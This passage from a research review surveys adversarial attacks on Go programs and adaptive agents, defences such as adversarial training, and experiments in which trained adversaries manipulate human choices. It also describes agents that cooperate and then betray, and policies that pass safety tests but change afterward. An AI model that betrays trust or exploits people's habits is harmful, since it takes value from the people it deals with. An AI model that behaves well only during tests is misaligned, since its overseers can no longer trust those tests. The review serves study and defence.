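More search helps, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also examined five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five when given a billion visits.

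The adversary is a weak Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. On a public server, it played more than 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves, which put it at a disadvantage, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of those opponents would have helped much.

### Defences and new attacks

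The obvious defence is adversarial training, which means continuing to train the victim against the adversary. For the runner, this cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. Training against both opponents worked better, though the ordinary blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48% before retraining. When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runners, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first. However, they had to trip the runners to win, which suggests that retraining had protected the runners against odd postures.

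KataGo's developer began a mild form of adversarial training in December 2022, starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version that used 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new versions, for the equivalent of 1,155 days on one graphics processor. The retrained adversary used a slightly different form of the same attack and won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

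In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own continued training on adversarial positions. The second alternated between training a victim and training an adversary for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer.

| Defence | New attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate |
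|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Adversarial positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, attacked by the last adversary | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, attacked by a separate adversary | Cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Training this adversary took 6% of the victim's compute. The separate adversary in the fourth row took less than 5%, but it won only 4% of games when the victim used 4,096 visits. The nine rounds therefore made the victim harder to attack. The vision transformer's losses show that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because an opponent with the same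 blind spot never exploits it.

The victim in each round quickly learned to beat the previous adversary, winning more than 95% of games with 256 visits. Finding the next attack took 18 times as much compute as defending against it. However, the victims did not generalise from one form of the cyclic attack to the next, although the differences hardly matter to a human player. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, if researchers can find ways to produce them with less compute.

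Other researchers have tried to provide this variety or to prove that adversarial training works. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) trains an agent against a diverse population of opponents instead of copies of itself. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) trains a network to imitate the victim, uses its predictions to train an adversary, then retrains the victim against a mixture of this adversary and an older one. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) proves that a form of adversarial training in which the two sides learn at different speeds converges to the most robust policy under mild conditions. The proof does not cover several independent attackers.

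More recent tests outside Go have found similar problems. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attack comes from agents that are not the victims' direct opponents. In one test, victims that retrained against three such agents did not settle on a policy and became much worse at their normal task. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) studied cooperative games, where an adversarial partner could sabotage the task. Its method rules out sabotage but still found a partner with which a policy trained by self-play scored 4.6 points in the cooking game Overcooked, compared with 240 when paired with a copy of itself. Training with related methods made policies more robust in a second game, but agents in the version tested could not react to their partners, so that result does not apply to agents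 that adapt.

### Can a fast adapter find such weaknesses?

All the trained adversaries described so far learned slowly, against victims that did not change. Training for 20 million steps amounts to at least 40,000 matches at RoboSumo's limit of 500 steps per match. A meta-learner in RoboSumo had 300 episodes, against an opponent that changed after every three episodes. Even an adversary that already had a working attack on KataGo needed extensive retraining after the program changed. The existence of adversarial policies is therefore not evidence that a meta-learned agent could find the same weaknesses within a few games.

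*Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (2024) provides better evidence that fast adapters can exploit simple habits. It trained an agent called PACE against 40 randomly chosen policies for Kuhn poker and tested it against ten others. PACE's average reward rose over 100 games. In the first ten, it played more aggressively, so about 64% of hands ended with both players showing their cards, which revealed more about how its opponent played.

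*AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes an agent with a memory of earlier hands, tested on Kuhn poker and the slightly larger Leduc poker. It exploited weak opponents, including some hand-written ones unlike those in training, and adjusted its play against strong ones. To check whether memory was responsible, the researchers hid the earlier hands from the agent. They attributed the exploitation to the part of the network that processes those hands. *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* claims success against any unknown opponent, but its evidence also comes from a limited set of generated opponents.

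A habit such as betting too often affects many hands, so a short record is enough to reveal it. KataGo's weakness appears only after a long and unusual sequence of moves, so an agent that loses a few ordinary games to KataGo learns nothing about the weakness and is unlikely to find the sequence by chance.

An agent could exploit such a weakness quickly if it already knew what to look for. The best example in the Go research is one of the researchers, a Go expert who studied the cyclic adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on a public server, and also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a very large advantage. He also beat Leela Zero, a different Go program. The cyclic adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against another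 program, ELF OpenGo.

The comparison suggests how meta-learning might help an attacker. Slow training could find a collection of attacks, and a meta-learner could then learn to try them and adjust whichever works. As of autumn 2026, no published experiment seems to have tested this. The closest experiments, in poker, use opponents with much more obvious weaknesses.

### Is a victim that adapts harder to exploit?

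A changing victim should be harder for a slowly adapting attacker to beat, because attacks are often tailored to one version of a program. As the first Go adversary continued training against the latest KataGo, its win rate against an older version fell to about 22%. A defender who switched from KataGo to Leela Zero after a few losses would reduce the cyclic adversary's win rate from 97% to about 6%. Switching would not have stopped the human expert, who could beat both programs.

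*Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) develops this defence more formally. Before each episode, the victim chooses from a small set of policies prepared in training, giving more weight to those that have earned more reward so far. The aim is low regret over the whole series of episodes instead of the best worst-case result in a single one. The set has to be small because the victim could not learn quickly enough which policy to use if it had to consider every possible one. The defence also needs at least one policy without the weakness under attack, which may be hard to find in Go, where the cyclic attack works on many programs.

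Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the victim while the attacker is still learning. Their results give some reason for optimism, since learning to stop a known attack took far less compute than finding it. But they did not test this, and their defences used ordinary training, which needs many more games than a meta-learned update.

However, adaptation also gives the attacker something new to manipulate. A meta-learner's behaviour changes during a match, but the rule for changing it usually stays fixed. An attacker can therefore treat the whole match as its environment, if the state includes the victim's memory or adapted parameters. The 2019 method then works as before, except that the adversary maximises its total return over many games. It might lose the first few on purpose to teach the victim a bad response, as the opponent that alternated rock and scissors did on a small scale.

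*Adversarial Cheap Talk* (2022) trains an adversary in roughly this way. The adversary can only add messages to what the victim observes, and its parameters stay fixed while the victim learns. After the victim finishes training, evolution strategies adjust the adversary according to how well the victim did. Lee and colleagues also trained opponents to exploit DUOS, and showed that a learned update rule can have weaknesses of its own and that adversarial training can reduce them, at least in matching pennies.

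*Safe adaptation in multiagent competition* comes closest to testing, in simulated robotics, whether adapting to one opponent makes an agent vulnerable to others. Two agents control different joints of the same robot, and one is rewarded for moving it forwards, the other for moving it backwards. The researchers first trained an opponent to exploit the agent. The agent then adapted to this opponent from a limited record of their games, while a second opponent trained to exploit the agent as it changed. The agent's results against the first opponent measure how well it adapts, and its results against the second measure whether adapting has made it vulnerable.

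To keep the agent from overfitting to the first exploiter, the researchers train it against a model of its opponent that matches the recorded games but stays close to five varied policies from earlier training. In the reported results, the agent adapted to the first opponent while remaining hard to exploit. This supports the idea that careless adaptation creates a new weakness, although the agent adapted through many training updates on a small amount of data, not through a meta-learned update.

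An attacker may also corrupt the data an agent adapts from. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies agents that adapt through memory while an attacker alters some of the rewards they observe. Adversarial training made them more robust, including against attacks they had not trained on. *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily* (2020) describes a related attack on image classifiers that learn from a few examples. Slight changes to those examples can make the adapted classifier mislabel new, unaltered images. An opponent in a game usually cannot change the agent's rewards or observations directly, but it can choose which moves the agent learns from.

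*L2E* includes a kind of adversarial training for agents that adapt quickly. It generates opponents that minimise the agent's reward after adaptation, then trains the agent's starting policy to adapt better to them. This targets weaknesses in how the agent adapts. However, each opponent keeps the same policy before and after the agent adapts, so the agent gets no practice against one that encourages a particular response and then changes its play to exploit that response.

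Nobody seems to have trained an adversary over whole matches against a Meta-PG wrestler, or against an agent with memory in a comparable physical game, so it is unclear whether adaptation makes these agents safer or easier to exploit. A direct test would train one adversary against an agent with adaptation on and another against the same agent with its policy frozen, then compare how much training each adversary needs and how often it wins.

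## Risks when adaptive policies face people and other AI systems

The attacks on KataGo and the simulated robots needed a victim whose parameters stayed fixed while the attacker trained. Researchers can't freeze a person, but they can fit a model to records of how people play, freeze that model and train an adversary against it, so people are possible targets too. An adaptive policy may also change after its safety tests, betray trust it has built, or end up in a damaging conflict with another adaptive system.

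### People as opponents

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained adversaries on models of human choice and then tested them on people. Training directly on people would have taken far too many games. Each model was a small recurrent network that predicted a person's next choice from past choices and rewards. In the two tasks where the adversary reacted to individuals, the network processed each participant's choices, and the adversary received the network's memory state as input before acting. The adversary's parameters stayed fixed, so it adapted through memory, as RL² does.

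In one task, participants chose between two squares 100 times and earned a cent each time their choice paid off. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares would pay. Its goal was to make people prefer one target square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. The 157 participants chose the target square 70% of the time. In simulations, the adversary assigned rewards to the other square when the model was unlikely to choose it.

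Another task required people to press a key at a common signal and not press it at a rare one. The adversary changed only the order of the signals. Participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary received no information about individual participants, so the result is evidence that a fixed sequence can mislead people, but not evidence that adapting to their behavior can.

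The closest task to an ordinary game was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a human investor received 20 units and could send any part of them to the adversary, the trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the trustee chose how much to return. One adversary was trained to maximise its own earnings. It made high repayments at first and then cut them sharply, and so earned significantly more from 209 people than a trustee that made random repayments.

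A hand-written algorithm can bias people's choices without a trained network. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describe one for the same kind of two-option task. It rewards the target option in a regular pattern that breaks off whenever the person tries the alternative. In a competition with 3,521 participants, it led people to choose the target 69.8% of the time, about as often as the trained adversary did. Participants who divided their choices fairly evenly collected 28 rewards, compared with 24.6 for the rest.

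Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that their algorithm beat all other entries in a competition to shape people's choices. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) concludes that quantitative models were the most successful way to shape behaviour in its task. The competition had separate tracks for fixed schedules and for schedules that reacted to the participant, which may explain the difference. Either way, an algorithm can steer people's choices without paying them more overall.

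People also have trouble with opponents that exploit their habits in a familiar game. In *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, adults played 300 rounds against one of eight programs, each exploiting a particular regularity in the player's moves. To avoid losing, participants had to notice their own pattern and disrupt it. *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024) notes that people in such games often try to outwit their opponent when random play would be optimal.

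The best reply to these concerns is that people adapt too. *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* (Sundvall and Dyson, 2022) found that participants played almost randomly against computer opponents they could not exploit, and learned to exploit the others. *Internal-state criticality in Bayesian-inverse-Bayesian inference* (2026) re-analysed data from rock-paper-scissors matches between people and programs. Patterns in people's play did not last as long against programs that exploited them as against programs with exploitable habits. The comparison pools two experiments with different participants, so it does not show that any one person changed how they played.

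Random play is a complete defence only in games like rock-paper-scissors. A person who invests at random in the trust game gives up much of the benefit of dealing with an honest trustee. However, the experiments involved stakes of only a few cents, and in the two-option task the adversary controlled the rewards, which an ordinary opponent cannot do. None of the experiments tested a meta-learner that had to learn a new person's habits within a few games. The results show that algorithms can exploit human choices in the laboratory, but it is an inference that a fast adapter could do so more effectively or when the stakes are higher.

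### Testing a policy that keeps changing

Developers who freeze a policy after testing can expect it to respond the same way to the same situations after release. A meta-learner's parameters and adaptation rule can also stay fixed, but its policy after several games depends on what happened in those games. A test that resets the agent before every game examines only its starting policy. If the agent adapts through memory, inspecting its parameters will not reveal how its policy has changed either, because the parameters stay the same.

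All but tiny games have too many possible records to test exhaustively. In ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can play 3¹⁰, or 59,049, different sequences. Suppose just one of them leads the agent to adopt a harmful policy. A tester who runs 1,000 matches against random opponents has a 1.7% chance of finding it, while an opponent that knows the sequence can play it every time. A thousand matches without a failure would suggest that failures are rare against random opponents, but would give little assurance against an opponent that looks for them.

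A test of the adapted policy would therefore have to run whole matches against opponents that learn, switch strategy and try to provoke bad updates. At various points, the tester would copy the agent, including its memory or adapted parameters, and test the copy without letting it adapt further. This would distinguish a harmful policy that the agent has already reached from a harmful response to the next few games. The tester could also train an adversary over whole matches, rewarding it for driving the agent into prohibited behaviour.

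Tests of adaptive policies need to record more than the final score. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and Bayesian agents bargaining under identical conditions. The Bayesian agents pursued profit aggressively and often rejected offers, people made concessions out of concern for fairness, and the language models accepted most offers, yet overall outcomes could look similar. An agent that accepts most offers may do well in such a comparison but be easy to exploit for an opponent that learns to make low offers.

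*Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) uses a two-option choice task and a repeated trust game to test whether language models withstand manipulation and adapt their strategy when conditions change. These tasks are closer to a match against an opponent than a list of unrelated questions is, but there are only two of them and both are simple.

Fixed policies also behave differently with different opponents, and freezing KataGo's policy did not make it safe from attack, but adaptive policies leave more to test. A tester of a fixed policy without memory between games has to cover the situations that can arise in one game, whereas with an adaptive policy every earlier game adds to the possibilities. Developers can limit this growth by clearing the memory after each match or restricting how many past games the agent may use. Meta-PG's restart from θ at each update has a similar effect.

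### Building trust and betraying it

An agent trained to maximize only its next reward gains nothing by repaying in the trust game. Training that also counts rewards from later rounds can teach the agent that repaying now leads to a larger investment later, but it also teaches the agent when repaying stops being worthwhile.

Suppose an investor sends 10 units in the first round and all 20 in each later round, but never invests again if the trustee returns less than half. After ten rounds, the totals are:

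| Trustee's policy | Trustee earns | Investor earns |
|---|---|---|
| Returns nothing from the start | 30 | 190 |
| Returns half in every round | 285 | 295 |
| Returns half nine times, then nothing | 315 | 265 |

The most profitable of these policies is honest for nine rounds, so a test that ends before the tenth would not distinguish it from the honest policy. Exploitation in this case takes part of a shared gain, and the investor still earns more than the 200 from never investing. An earlier betrayal with larger stakes could be worse for the investor.

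Betrayal depends on knowing when the game will end. If each round is followed by another with probability c, and the investor sends 20 units each round, a trustee that always returns half can expect a total of 30/(1 − c). One that returns nothing gets 60 now and nothing afterwards. Returning half therefore earns more if c is greater than 0.5. A self-interested agent thus has a reason to keep cooperating in a long relationship with no known end.

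The profit-seeking adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues behaved much like the third policy in the table, except that it cut its repayments earlier. It also returned nothing in the last round. Meta-MAPG similarly cooperated early and then defected in games between artificial agents. Both agents learned this behaviour through training to maximise their total reward, without being instructed to deceive.

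It is less certain that commercial negotiators would learn the same behaviour. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains a language model to negotiate by reinforcement learning, so the strategy becomes part of the model itself. Such training could encourage late betrayal if the reward covers a series of deals with the same partner and ignores the partner's losses, but the method alone is not evidence that this happens.

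In *Facing the Grim Truth*, participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against robot opponents. The game ended at a random time, and theory predicted a constant rate of cooperation. But participants commonly cooperated at first and defected later, and they may have been trying to defect in what they guessed was the last round. In the conquest game studied in *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), people followed through on what they had negotiated 65.4% of the time and the reference AI agents 70.2%, a gap only slightly larger than the combined error of the two figures. Agents deceived others more often when prompted to negotiate aggressively.

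An adaptive agent is not necessarily less trustworthy than a person, but the scale at which it can be used is a stronger reason for concern. A company could use one trained policy with thousands of customers, each meeting it for the first time. Unless customers shared information, new ones would not know that it had betrayed others.

### When adaptive systems meet

If both sides learn, each may try to make the other give way. The shaping agents in Chicken and the tandem bicycle game showed that this can leave both worse off. Experiments with people show the incentives in a more realistic setting, but they do not involve two adaptive machines.

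In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, Ferraz and Houf (2026) had 1,395 people bid in a live auction for a prize of 100 points. Both bidders pay their final bid, but only the higher bidder wins. Suppose the first player has bid 100 and the second 95. The second player loses 95 points by giving up, but only 5 by bidding 105 and winning. The first player then faces the same choice, so bids can rise far above the value of the prize.

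Participants played 30 rounds against either another person or an AI agent. Facing an agent lowered the typical closing price by 9.3% of the prize's value, so the agents reduced escalation on that measure. But both players made a profit in only 5.1% of pairs with an agent, compared with 14.9% of human pairs. Two people sometimes took turns winning at low prices, which the agents seldom did. The agents had learned from 206 human pairs, and both players made a profit in only 28 of them, so the agents had few examples of this turn-taking.

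These agents did not learn during the match, and the experiment included no matches between two agents. It is therefore evidence that agents trained on competitive play can miss a profitable truce, but not that adaptation causes conflict. An agent that adapts could worsen conflict by learning to hold out longer, or reduce it by learning to take turns.

The faster side may also exploit the slower one without open conflict. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closest to testing this in a real market. AI agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 of the company's employees, who did not intervene in the negotiations. In two of the four parallel markets, some agents used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, and others used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

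For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are considerable given the median price of $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale with a midpoint of 4. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 those from Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce.

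Anthropic varied the models' general capability, not how fast they adapted, and the participants were volunteers from a single company. The result still makes it plausible that people represented by a model that adapts more slowly would lose money without noticing. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* offers weak evidence on speed, with only ten human participants. Its best model adapted faster than people did when an opponent suddenly changed strategy, but the people cooperated more in the long run.

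However, tough bargaining does not always lead to better results. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) analysed a large competition between AI negotiators that followed prompts written by the entrants. Warmth was important to success. Dominance helped agents claim more of the value in the deals they reached, but had no significant effect on other outcomes. In Project Deal, instructions to negotiate aggressively made no significant difference to prices once the analysis accounted for the sellers' asking prices. An agent that adapts to its partners has some reason to remain agreeable if they can walk away.

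Research on such interactions belongs to the field of cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) includes the agenda of a workshop on the subject held that year at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that other surveys of AI risk mostly concern individual systems, and covers problems that arise when several interact. Its categories include conflict, collusion, information asymmetries, and commitment and trust.

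A fast learner's exploitation of a slow one has no separate category there, but it could involve an information asymmetry, if one side can predict the other's updates, or a failure of commitment, if the faster side breaks a promise. Collusion is a case where two systems adapt to each other successfully but can harm somebody else. One case study concerns pricing algorithms in the German petrol market. If two sellers' algorithms learn to avoid a price war, the sellers benefit but their customers pay more.

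### The case for adaptation

A policy that cannot adapt cannot respond to exploitation. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used for LOLA, an agent that always cooperates loses 300 points over 100 rounds against an opponent that always defects. Tit-for-tat loses 201, because it cooperates only in the first round. Two tit-for-tat players lose only 100 each. Reciprocity protects the agent while giving up little, and it makes cooperation worthwhile for the opponent. LOLA agents learned this kind of policy.

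Machines that deal with people may need protection from exploitation. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared 600 participants in Japan with 604 in the United States in two single-round games. The Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with other people, whereas the Japanese participants treated both alike. An adaptive agent could not punish anyone within a single round, but over repeated rounds it could stop cooperating with people who take advantage of it. How readily it should do so may depend on where it is used.

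Influence over people can also be used to make outcomes fairer. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a second trustee by the same method, changing only the reward, to make its total earnings equal to the investor's. When it played against 155 people, the gap in earnings was smaller than with either random repayments or the profit-seeking trustee.

Physical damage is another reason to allow adaptation. If the six-legged robot that lost the use of two legs had been forbidden to adapt, its policy could not have changed in harmful ways, but it would also have kept a gait that no longer suited its body. How freely an agent should be allowed to adapt therefore depends on whether it is adapting to a broken leg or to a person's weaknesses. The two can be hard to separate in a policy that learns only from reward.

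### Safeguards

Developers could limit how far a policy may move from one they have tested. For example, the agent might use the tested policy in 90% of rounds and the adapted one in the rest. If the tested trustee returns 30 units on an investment of 20 and the adapted trustee returns nothing, the investor gets back an average of 3 units less per round than under the tested policy alone, instead of 30 less. But the limit also weakens the agent's defence, because an agent whose tested policy always cooperates would keep cooperating in at least 90% of rounds with an opponent that always defects.

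Limiting how much a network's parameters change is a less reliable way to limit changes in its behaviour, because a small change in parameters can cause a large change in behaviour. Clearing the agent's memory prevents it from building up a detailed model of a person, but also erases the record that reciprocity depends on. Methods for safe exploitation do not address the risks to the other party, because they protect only the agent.

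Changing the reward more directly addresses the incentive to exploit other players. Suppose the agent maximises its own return plus λ times the other player's. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns the agent 1 extra point and takes 2 from the other player. If λ is above one half, the agent always prefers to cooperate, even with a player who always defects, so it no longer has an incentive to exploit others but can be exploited itself.

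Rewarding equal earnings has a different weakness. If the reward measures only the gap between players, it ignores how much they earn in total. In one round of the trust game, both players can finish with 15 units after an investment of 5, or with 30 after an investment of 20, and the reward is the same. A better objective would include both the total and how evenly it is split, but designers would still have to decide how to weigh the two.

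*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* tested how people respond to selfish, altruistic and fair agents. In the experiment, 1,152 students in China played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. People tend to cooperate less with machines than with each other, and only the fair agents overcame this "machine penalty". This favours rewarding fairness over pure generosity, at least in brief encounters where a person cannot build a relationship with one agent.

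A reward of this kind also needs a good measure of the other party's interests. The fairness ratings in Project Deal would not have shown that people with the weaker model were getting worse prices. If developers trained an agent on its partners' reported satisfaction, it could learn to leave them content with a bad deal. Actual payoffs are a better measure when available, but in a real negotiation an agent may not know what a deal is worth to the other side.

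Disclosure is a more modest measure. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, but doesn't specify what else they should disclose. Ferraz and Houf varied what they told participants about their opponent independently of who the opponent was. The label "an AI" had no detectable effect on prices. Telling people they might face an AI trained to play optimally lowered prices by 8.8% of the value of the prize, but also made both players 4.6 percentage points less likely to profit together. A more informative label may make people more cautious without helping them reach an arrangement that benefits both sides.

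Tests against learning opponents could reveal failures that changes to the reward have not prevented, provided that the opponents learn the way the real ones do. Dezfouli and colleagues trained an adversary on human choices, and it led real participants to choose the target 70% of the time. They also tried it against Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates the value of each action. It led the algorithm to choose the target 55.2% of the time, only slightly above an even split. A tester who used Q-learning as a substitute for people would have concluded that this adversary was nearly harmless.
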